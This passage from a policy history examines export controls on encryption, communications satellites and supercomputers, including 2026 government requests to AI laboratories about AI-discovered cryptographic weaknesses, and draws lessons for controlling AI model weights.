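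Brokat, a German company, exploited the gap by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue by then, because the company had used it to win customers for other products. Brokat went bankrupt in 2001, so its lead did not last. The Council could not confidently estimate the total cost of the controls to American companies. It thought the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but estimates of that market differed by a factor of more than 100.

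The intelligence agencies argued that much of the foreign traffic they intercepted was still unencrypted and that the export controls helped to keep it that way. They had secret files, which their critics could not see, to prove how much the NSA read and what the government learned from it. But they could not easily prove that the controls were the reason so much traffic was unencrypted, since few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to buy it.

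Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the classified details mattered in particular operations but were "not essential to the big picture" of policy. Their conclusion is the best available evidence on the agencies' case because they had seen material that the critics had not. The Council accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. It also judged that the controls could hold back products but not knowledge, and that wide use of encryption was inevitable in the long run.

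The Council recommended relaxing the controls without ending them, beginning with free export of 56-bit DES. Keeping some limits would give the NSA time to adapt and let officials see the effect of each step before taking the next. This was a sensible way to handle releases that nobody could take back, though the Council chose a poor first step. It expected DES to be good enough for most commercial uses for another decade, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

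### Later attempts to regain access

On September 13, 2001, two days after the terrorist attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a worldwide requirement that encryption products give governments a way to decrypt data. He dropped the idea within about five weeks without introducing a bill. Political conditions for a new restriction have rarely been better, but by then strong encryption was built into browsers and banking systems, and many foreign programmers could supply it. In 1996, the National Research Council had predicted that such a requirement would be difficult in practice because users could encrypt a file with a free program before passing it through any approved system.

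American agencies looked for other ways to get at encrypted data. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the case after a third party unlocked the phone. These methods could give officials access to particular systems, but they did not restore general control over encryption.

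Britain went further in January 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts users' online backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple challenged it before a tribunal and, in February, stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build a way in. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October the press was reporting that Britain had issued a second order in September, limited to British users. Apple was still withholding the feature from them then. The law forbids a company from disclosing such an order, so outsiders have difficulty knowing whether one is in force.

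Britain could affect the feature because Apple controls both the software and the servers that hold the backups. The order did not affect free encryption programs, so British users can still encrypt files before uploading them, but those who rely on Apple's settings lost the protection. A new restriction on a hosted service can therefore take effect quickly but miss the criminals who try hardest to avoid it.

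### Export-grade encryption in 2015

After January 2000, American companies no longer had to weaken the encryption in software they exported, but the weak methods remained in their products. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server agree on an encryption method that both support. For years, many servers continued to support the 1990s export methods in case an old browser needed them.

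Researchers in France and at Microsoft demonstrated the danger in March 2015 with an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, could change a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then sent a 512-bit public key, the old legal maximum. Because of a programming error, several major browsers accepted this key, which they had not asked for. The attacker could work out the matching secret key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic. Many servers used the same weak key for days or longer, so one calculation could compromise many visitors' connections.

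More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's public website, accepted the export method when the researchers announced FREAK.

That May, a larger group of researchers published Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which is another method for two computers to agree on a key. This time the flaw was in the connection protocol itself, so a browser could be vulnerable even if its programmers had made no mistake. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

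Nobody had required these modes for 15 years. Removing them took new browser versions and changes by the operators of a very large number of servers, few of whom knew the modes were there. The NSA had wanted to read foreign targets' communications, but the control left a weakness that any attacker could use against Americans. Some of the weakened software also came from outside the United States. OpenSSL, one of the programs vulnerable to FREAK, grew out of a library that two Australians had written beyond the reach of the American controls, and it supported the export modes so that it could communicate with American products.

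### How far encryption resembles an AI model

Published model weights resemble PGP in that a government that regrets their release cannot recall the copies. Both technologies are also dual-use. Encryption hides a bank's transfers and a terrorist's plans, and a model that finds software flaws can help whoever runs it. Officials set a numerical limit for each technology, and progress in computing soon undermined both limits. 40-bit keys became too weak to protect people, and models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations became powerful enough to worry about.

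AI resembles encryption much less in how easily someone can make a substitute. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, and a competent programmer could build a working cipher from a published description. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of money as well as know-how. Governments can therefore slow the development of rival models in ways they never could with encryption. The National Research Council's conclusion that controls cannot contain knowledge probably still holds for AI, but a would-be rival can do less with knowledge alone.

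PGP also ran on each user's own machine, so nobody could switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The history of encryption is a good guide to what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights, but not while the model remains hosted.

An old copy of a good cipher stays useful longer than an old copy of an AI model. A message encrypted with a 128-bit key in the 1990s may still be unreadable today, while a downloaded model falls behind newer ones within months. Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, and its dangers come from what it hides, whereas a model can carry out an attack. So although releasing encryption turned out reasonably well, that is only weak evidence for releasing a dangerous model.

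Bernstein's argument may not apply to model weights either. He had written source code that other mathematicians could read, and Judge Patel treated it as a way of expressing ideas. But nobody writes weights by hand or can read them as an argument. A developer relying on the First Amendment would probably do better to defend the model's published documentation or its answers.

### The NSA's request to AI laboratories

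In 2026 officials began restricting cryptography again, this time because of what AI models could discover about it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei also reports that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

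Accounts of the pause differ. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stopped at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google paused in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every laboratory had complied. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of December 5.

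The two companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics.

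The NSA is considering more formal limits. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. It is also considering limits on commercial users' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. It was unclear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the government's role and called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it.

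A first look would give the NSA conflicting incentives, because its job includes both breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones. The agency could exploit a weakness until others learned of it. On December 2 it publicly urged a move to post-quantum methods, which is somewhat reassuring because that move will close off some of its own opportunities to break codes.

The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian argued that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". In the 1990s the government tried to contain methods that were already in textbooks. Far fewer people know the new findings, so secrecy has a better chance of working, though perhaps not for long. One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days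 behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could be capable of the same discoveries by early 2027 and would have little reason to announce them.

The government could end the pause with a telephone call, and the laboratories could resume the research at once, though they could not recover the lost time. The clearance rule would be harder to undo in practice. American laboratories employ many foreign experts, who would have to seek exemptions or leave the work to American colleagues, and some might take jobs abroad. One source warned that foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own results if those results were classified.

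Secrecy about these weaknesses matters most until people stop relying on the vulnerable encryption methods. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. The change will protect new messages but not those that someone has already recorded, which could become readable whenever the attack methods leak or another laboratory finds them.

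## Communications satellites, released in 1996 and restricted again in 1999

The US government regained control of communications satellite exports after giving it up, which it never did with encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved the last commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's less strict rules. Congress moved all commercial communications satellites back to the munitions rules on March 15, 1999, and most stayed under them until November 2014.

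### Two licensing systems

The State Department licenses munitions under the Arms Export Control Act, which lets officials disregard commercial interests. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items and must weigh trade as well as security. Schinasi (1998) compared the two systems in *Export Controls*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

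| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | State, with advice from Defense | Five agencies, with Commerce in the chair |
| Countries covered | All | Depends on the item and the danger |
| Timing | Hard to predict | Set periods for each stage |
| Notice to Congress | Required for satellites | Rarely required |
| Effect of the 1993 missile sanctions on China | Satellite exports stopped | Satellite exports continued |

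State could refuse a licence simply by declaring the export contrary to American interests. But by September 1998 neither State nor Commerce had ever refused one for a satellite launch, so the conditions attached to each licence mattered more than the power to refuse. State's licences came with Defense Department monitors, who attended technical meetings and watched over the satellite at the launch site, but Commerce's at first did not. Three Hughes satellites were launched from China in 1995 and 1996 with no monitor present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

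### The move to Commerce

American satellite manufacturers wanted to use Chinese rockets because American launches cost two to four times as much. President Reagan first allowed them to do so in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the president waived the ban. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers, covering 20 satellite projects.

Congress favoured looser licensing at the time. According to an official's account in SpaceNews, both houses voted in 1990 and 1992 to move satellite licensing to Commerce, and no other country treated satellites as munitions. In October 1992 State gave up licensing satellites that had none of nine militarily useful features, such as resistance to jamming and direct links between satellites. Ten months later the United States imposed sanctions on China for sending missile technology to Pakistan. The sanctions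 held up only the satellites that State still licensed, which gave manufacturers another reason to prefer Commerce.

In October 1995 the Secretary of State refused to transfer the rest, after a study by technical experts from several agencies. Commerce appealed to the president, and Clinton overruled State in March 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes his reasons as chiefly commercial. The new rules took effect that autumn.

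The administration could cite the satellites' civilian purpose and other countries' laxer rules, but it had no finding that the satellites were harmless. GAO's *Export Controls* (1997) found that they were still militarily sensitive. Officials tried to address that concern by requiring a majority of the five agencies to approve each licence. The Defense Department still lost influence, because State had routinely deferred to it on security and Defense now had to persuade other agencies or take its objection to the cabinet.

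### The Intelsat 708 accident

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after launch. China reported six deaths, and other accounts put the number near 100. It was the third Chinese failure with an American-built satellite in just over three years. Insurers refused to cover more launches until outside experts had reviewed China's investigation.

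Wah Lim, a Loral vice-president, chaired the review committee, which included engineers from Loral, its competitor Hughes and European companies. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May, interviewed more than 100 people and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis.

The Chinese team had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which tracks the direction the rocket is pointing. The committee replied that this explanation did not fit the flight data and suggested two other places to look. About ten days after receiving the report, Chinese engineers began testing one of those places and found the fault there.

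Loral had faxed the report to Beijing without an export licence. A Defense Department analyst learned of this from a trade newspaper. He warned Loral, which disclosed its part in the review to the State Department in June.

Loral had launched Intelsat 708 under State Department licences, and that stricter system still applied when the company sent the fax without asking for permission. The new rules moving satellites to Commerce were not yet in force, so Clinton's decision did not cause this lapse.

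An earlier case at Hughes gave Congress a better reason to distrust Commerce. After a Chinese rocket destroyed the Apstar-2 satellite in January 1995, Hughes spent months investigating the cause with Chinese engineers. One Commerce licensing officer cleared Hughes's report for release to China without consulting State or Defense. The Defense Department first saw the documents in July 1998 and then concluded that Hughes had shown the Chinese how to correct serious flaws in how they calculated stresses on a rocket.

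### What the Cox Committee found

The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that federal prosecutors were investigating Loral and Hughes. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on December 30 and published a censored version in May 1999.

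The committee found that both companies had broken the law by giving China technical help without licences, and that the help had made Chinese rockets more reliable. It judged that China could use what it learned in future ballistic missiles. It also found that Motorola had not taught China to design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket, which some feared China would adapt for warheads. Nobody recovered the encryption equipment on Intelsat 708, but the committee concluded that it had most likely burned in the crash.

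The main dispute was over how much a satellite rocket has in common with a missile. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compared 11 kinds of technology and found that six were the same in both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) were more sceptical that the particular help Hughes and Loral gave was useful for missiles. Its chapter on missiles was by Lewis Franklin, who had spent his career studying Soviet and Chinese rockets. Hughes had advised on the large, delicate nose cone that protects a satellite, and Franklin thought China would choose something simpler for a missile. He also doubted that China would use the corrected guidance unit in its mobile missiles, which have to work in different conditions. He accepted that Chinese engineers had learned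 something from watching Western ones investigate a failure rigorously.

Government experts also disagreed. In 1996 the CIA saw no proliferation concern in Loral's report, but in 1997 a Defense Department office concluded that the two companies had harmed national security. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed. It thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more, but that the American information could still improve later missiles.

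Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee who had voted for its report, gives the narrowest version of the charge in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. He writes that Chinese rockets and missiles may have become more reliable, but that the transfers did not improve their range, payload or accuracy.

China's launch record fits that view. Of the 28 American satellites that Chinese rockets had carried by 1999, three failed to reach orbit, roughly one in ten. From October 1996 through 2002, China reported 27 successful launches in a row. If each launch had a one-in-ten chance of failure, a run that long would happen only about 6 percent of the time (0.9²⁷), so the rockets probably had improved. The record can't show how much of the improvement came from Loral and Hughes, because Chinese engineers were also working on the problem.

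Neither Loral nor Hughes faced a criminal trial. Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million in 2002, without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. They acknowledged that such help could aid missile development.

### Back to the munitions list

Clinton signed the law on October 17, 1998, more than two months before the Cox Committee approved its report, so members of Congress voted without the fullest account of what China had gained. Johnston and colleagues complained that Congress had attached the change to a defence bill without hearings or floor debate, but congressional committees had held about 20 hearings on the allegations that year.

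The law returned every commercial satellite to the munitions list and took away the president's power to remove them. It required manufacturers to pay for Defense Department monitors at any launch outside the NATO countries and other major allies. It also required a separate licence for any accident inquiry. This licence requirement dealt most directly with what had gone wrong, and Congress could have enacted it without returning satellites to the munitions list.

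Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the transfer, and his staff reportedly drafted an order to keep a role for Commerce. Six committee chairmen warned him against the order. In January the State Department told Congress that no order was necessary.

The restriction then worked much as Congress intended. China launched four American satellites in December 1998 and June 1999 under approvals that Commerce had already given. After those launches, no president waived the Tiananmen ban for a satellite licensed as a munition, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Chinese rockets carried no commercial satellites from 2000 to 2002. The 1999 law was one reason, and new missile sanctions that blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001 were another.

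The State Department also held up sales that were already under way. Loral had a $200 million contract to supply China with the Chinasat-8 satellite and had planned to launch it in May 1999. The department returned the licence application in January 2001 without approving or denying it.

American officials could also stop some sales by foreign companies. Under the munitions rules, anyone re-exporting a satellite needed permission if it contained a controlled American part, however small. China once tried to buy a complete set of European imaging satellites, and the rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology.

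Defense Department engineers monitored more than 100 launches over the next decade and knew of no unauthorised transfer. They could have missed some, and the assessment came from their own department. Still, engineers are much less likely to fax a report by mistake when a monitor is present.

China's space programme kept growing, and the control did not stop the country from building its own satellites and parts. China made 15 launches in 2010, all for domestic purposes, one more than the United States. The Defense and State Departments acknowledged that China had made significant advances without legal access to American space technology.

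### The cost to American manufacturers

The Satellite Industry Association, which represented the manufacturers, told members of Congress in 2001 that the American share of orders had collapsed. Its figures cover American and European orders for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. The European numbers below are calculated from the American orders and shares it gave.

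| Year | American orders | European orders (approximate) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 19 | 6 | 76 percent |
| 2000 | 13 | 16 | 45 percent |

If American companies had kept their 1997 share, they would have won about 22 of the 29 orders in 2000 instead of 13. The association also claimed that California alone had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs.

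A slump in telecommunications, the usual rival explanation, cannot explain the lost share in the association's figures, because total orders rose from 25 to 29 between the two years compared. It can explain hard times at American factories after 2000. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and Boeing reported much weaker demand.

Those figures have other weaknesses. The association chose the best American year as its starting point, and with so few orders, a handful of contracts could shift the share by ten percentage points or more. The euro also lost over a quarter of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and late 2000, which made European satellites cheaper. Commercial launches on American rockets fell too, from 22 in 1998 to 7 in 2000. If the controls on sending satellites abroad had any effect on American launch companies, it should have been to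 help them, so something else was hurting the industry.

The behaviour of buyers and competitors is the best evidence that the controls themselves reduced American sales. Johnston and colleagues reported in December 1999 that some foreign customers were already unwilling to buy American satellites because the State Department could not process licences predictably. The French company Alcatel began selling satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained nothing subject to the US munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In April 2005, about six years after Congress restored the control, a Long March rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6, for a Hong Kong company. China was back in the commercial launch business with a European substitute for American satellites.

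The satellites advertised as ITAR-free contained controlled electronic parts from Aeroflex, an American company. Aeroflex had sold these and other controlled parts without the right licences, and in 2013 it reached an $8 million settlement with the State Department. Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the line, but by then several of the satellites were in orbit.

Market-share figures probably understate the harm to small suppliers and universities. A foreign manufacturer could avoid months of paperwork by replacing one American connector. Universities building research satellites had to register as munitions contractors and get a security plan approved before holding even preliminary scientific discussions with foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security later surveyed space companies and found that many did not understand the rules.

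### Fourteen years to loosen the law

Members of Congress soon tried to undo the transfer. Representative Sam Gejdenson introduced a bill in May 2000 to return satellites to Commerce. Representatives Howard Berman and Dana Rohrabacher tried again in 2001 and gained the support of the House International Relations Committee, but the Armed Services Committee removed their proposal the next year and the full House never voted on it. Supporters of the munitions rules could cite a 2001 GAO finding that licences took about as long at Commerce as at State.

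In Section 1248 of the defence law passed in October 2009, Congress ordered the Defense and State Departments to assess the risk of moving satellites back within 180 days. Their interim report, delivered in May 2011, found the risk manageable (Space Daily's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011)). They delivered the final report in April 2012, about two years late.

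The departments' experts reviewed the munitions list item by item and concluded that communications satellites without classified parts, and less powerful imaging satellites, were neither unique to the military nor critical to national security. Other countries sold equivalents under lighter rules, so the extra American restrictions gave "no noticeable benefit to national security". The departments also reported that in 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and 4 percent with conditions. It refused the remaining 0.3 percent, about six applications, or returned them for lack of information.

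The departments warned that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites for basic military communications or for jamming, and that China was likely to divert civilian technology to its armed forces. They recommended lighter rules for allies and a near-total ban for China. Under that ban, a European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would be subject to American control. They also wanted launch services and accident inquiries to stay under munitions rules, because they worried more about engineers sharing know-how than about the hardware.

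The departments had an interest in the outcome, because they were asking Congress to restore a power it had taken from the president. But the Defense Department had been among the strongest opponents of the 1996 release, so its support for a second release carries some weight.

In December 2012, Congress passed a law that let the president take satellites off the munitions list but barred their export to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. President Obama signed it on January 2, 2013, a little over 14 years after Clinton signed the law that restricted them. Commerce and State published the new rules in May 2014, and most satellites moved to Commerce that November.

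Clinton's release lasted just over two years, and the restriction that followed lasted more than 15. In 1998 Congress barred the president from loosening the control alone, because it did not trust him with the decision. Without that provision, a president could probably have loosened it earlier, as officials did with encryption and have since done with AI chips. Instead, the control stayed in force long after the departments that ran it thought most of it useless.

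### Why Congress could restore the control

Three American companies, Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin, built most of the satellites that went to China, so officials knew whom to regulate. A satellite and its launch cost about $250 million and took years to arrange, and nobody could send one abroad unnoticed. Buyers could not copy a satellite, so to get another they had to return to a manufacturer that needed an export licence.

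Congress could do nothing about Chinese-owned satellites already in orbit. They kept working, and Defense Department officials worried that China's armed forces used some of them. But satellites usually wear out within about 15 years, so a ban on new ones gradually affects the whole fleet.

Know-how doesn't wear out in the same way. After May 1996, Chinese engineers knew where the Long March 3B's fault was and how Western engineers would have looked for it. Loral tried to retrieve the copies of the report it had sent to the committee's foreign members, but the engineers in Beijing had already read it.

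## High-performance computers and the rising export threshold

Supercomputers were relatively easy to control in the early 1980s because only a few American and Japanese companies built them, for tens of millions of dollars each, and the manufacturers' own engineers installed and serviced them. The US government required an export licence for the fastest ones because they could help a foreign government design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines. As ordinary computers later reached the same speeds, officials repeatedly raised the speed above which a licence was required.

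### A speed limit for exports

From 1984 the United States and Japan coordinated exports of about ten computers, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments.

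An exporter calculates a computer's MTOPS from its hardware specifications, without running a program. The formula mainly reflects how many operations the processors could theoretically perform each second and the length of the numbers they handle. It gives every exporter a clear answer, but it largely leaves out how fast the processors receive data from memory and from each other, which often determines how fast a program runs. MTOPS measure speed, whereas the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights applied to the total number of operations in a training run.

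In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and buyers in countries such as Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. The difficult cases were the 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

| Announced | Speed above which exports to tier 3 countries needed a licence (MTOPS) |
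|---|---|
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | New unit of measurement |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002. Desktop computers improved at a similar pace. A 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at 408 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktops of 2004 between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

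The policy changed little in practice, because officials were mostly raising the limit to keep up with hardware that anyone could buy. The 1998 limit was about 17 times the rating of a Pentium II. The August 2000 limit was seven to nine times the rating of the fastest mass-market chips, and the 2002 limit was 29 times the rating of Intel's Itanium server chip.

### Upgrades and clusters

The licence requirement applied to each computer as shipped, so a buyer could import a machine below the limit and upgrade it past the limit later. Many mid-1990s computers had room for extra processors. A customer could buy a basic version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processor boards without telling the manufacturer.

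A buyer could also link ordinary computers into a cluster, using standard network equipment and free software that divided the work among them. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit President Clinton would set in August 2000. In December 2000 GAO concluded that the control was ineffective because countries could still assemble more computing power than they could buy in one machine without a licence.

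Clusters could replace supercomputers only for some tasks. In 1995 the networks joining them were 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than those inside a supercomputer. Clusters worked well when each computer could work alone for a long time, for example on its own batch of images, but badly when each part of a calculation depended on its neighbours, as in weather forecasting. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. The 70,000 figure therefore shows that MTOPS were a poor basis for a control, but not that a cluster could do everything a supercomputer with that rating could.

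### The Stanford method

Goodman and colleagues argued that a speed limit makes sense only under three conditions. Some important military work must need a fast computer, a hostile country must have the scientists and industry to make use of one, and the government must be able to keep it from them. They then looked for a gap between the computers foreigners could already get and the computers military work required. The method can be applied to other technologies:

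1. Find the most powerful product that the government cannot realistically control. Small, cheap, easily upgraded products that dealers sell in large numbers are the hardest to track, especially once a second-hand market develops. If a restricted country makes something better itself, use that instead. This is the lower bound, and a limit below it burdens honest buyers without stopping determined ones.
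2. For each dangerous use, find the least powerful product that would do the job acceptably. This may be far less powerful than the one people now use. The Stanford team asked the engineers who did the work.
3. Set aside every use that falls below the lower bound, because the control can no longer prevent it. The least demanding use that remains gives the upper bound.
4. Set the limit between the two bounds. If there is a large market just above the lower bound and few dangerous uses, consider giving up those uses for the sake of the sales.
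5. Repeat the exercise at least once a year. If no gap remains, the control no longer has a purpose.

The team put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It assumed that a workstation-type computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when many had been sold and owners were starting to replace them. One group of military uses, including radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. The gap between the lower bound and these uses was narrow, and the team expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

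The administration's civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of that gap. But despite the advice to review the limit annually, officials left it there until July 1999, about two years after the team expected such computers to be uncontrollable.

For AI models, the lower bound would be what the best open-weight model can do, and the upper bound would be the least capable model that gives serious help with, say, a cyberattack. Setting the upper bound would probably be the hardest step. With computers, an aircraft designer could say which machine a job needed because people had already done that job on several machines.

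### GAO's objections

GAO reviewed the 1996 decision two years later and found that the evidence for it was weak. The Stanford team had not shown empirically that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were or soon would be uncontrollable. For instance, the team reported that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, and it did not estimate what better tracking would cost. The departments had asked the team to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers, but it described only American uses. Its lead author told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data.

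The administration raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 when the study had concluded that export controls could not work for any computer below 4,000.

GAO and the Commerce Department disagreed about what made a computer "available". GAO looked for foreign manufacturers and found few. American companies dominated sales abroad, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and the best confirmed Chinese, Indian and Russian machines reached only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. Commerce called GAO's test a Cold War concept and argued that buyers could get computers through many channels, whoever made them.

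GAO was right that the evidence was weak, but Commerce described the market more accurately. A Chinese laboratory did not need a computer made in China if thousands of American ones were being sold by dealers and second-hand sellers. GAO's findings on clusters in 2000 support Commerce's view, since people built clusters largely from American parts.

GAO's later reviews examined how presidents justified each increase. From late 1997, the law required presidents to tell Congress about foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found that President Clinton's 1999 report discussed the importance of a strong American computer industry instead of the effect on national security. His August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. GAO also found the January 2001 increase to 85,000 inadequately justified.

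Officials based the limits largely on forecasts from manufacturers, which wanted to export more. They chose 28,000 because companies expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be common by early 2001. The 2002 limit of 190,000 anticipated servers with 32 Itanium chips, but GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a system, IT World Canada reported. In this case the government seems to have released computers before they were widely available, so obsolescence does not explain every increase.

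### The computers that reached weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian, and some judged badly. Commerce approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Over the same period, exports rose from about 300 computers to 3,330, even though the later figure left out the slowest ones.

| Recipient | Computers | Outcome |
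|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory | Several from Silicon Graphics, sold in 1996 | Unclear whether any came back |
| Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory | 16 from IBM, by McLoughlin and Fergusson's count | Not returned; Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre that opened in the same town in October 1999 |
| Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese military research institute | One from Sun Microsystems, sold in 1997 | Returned to the United States in November 1997 |

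Silicon Graphics (1997) said its Russian customer had promised to use the computers to model pollution. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, admitted "errors in judgment". The company said it had not known that Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. But a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

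The IBM subsidiary responsible for the Arzamas-16 sale pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. American officials first insisted that Russia return the computers, but after two years of negotiation they settled for having them moved. The Sun computer had gone to Changsha through a Hong Kong distributor without a licence, and it came back within the year. A government needs the other government's cooperation to get a computer back, and its return does not undo any calculations the laboratory has already run.

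### Congress slows the relaxation

Congress responded in November 1997 with the defence authorisation act for 1998. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and an objection from any of them meant the exporter needed a licence. American officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the notification level, but the new level took effect only six months after he reported to Congress.

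By 1999 Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices were selling single processors that exceeded the 2,000 threshold. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for export to tier 3 countries, nearly half of them to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 required a licence.

During the visits, inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not what it was calculating. China reportedly agreed to inspections only in June 1998 and still refused access to some advanced computers. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some for computers too slow to need a licence any more.

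In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on these computers because there was no meaningful way to measure them. He kept the controls because the 1998 act required them, and advised the next administration to seek the act's repeal. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Congress had made the controls slower to relax but no more effective.

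### How much time the control bought

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, approved a replacement for MTOPS called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of long numbers, which scientific simulations rely on, and weights the result. The United States adopted it in 2006.

By then presidents had raised the limit many times, but they were usually responding to computers that were already on sale or soon would be. The restrictions therefore tended to lose their practical effect before presidents legally relaxed them. A president could have lowered the limit again, but officials would have had to license exports of ordinary office equipment, and the computers already abroad would have stayed there.

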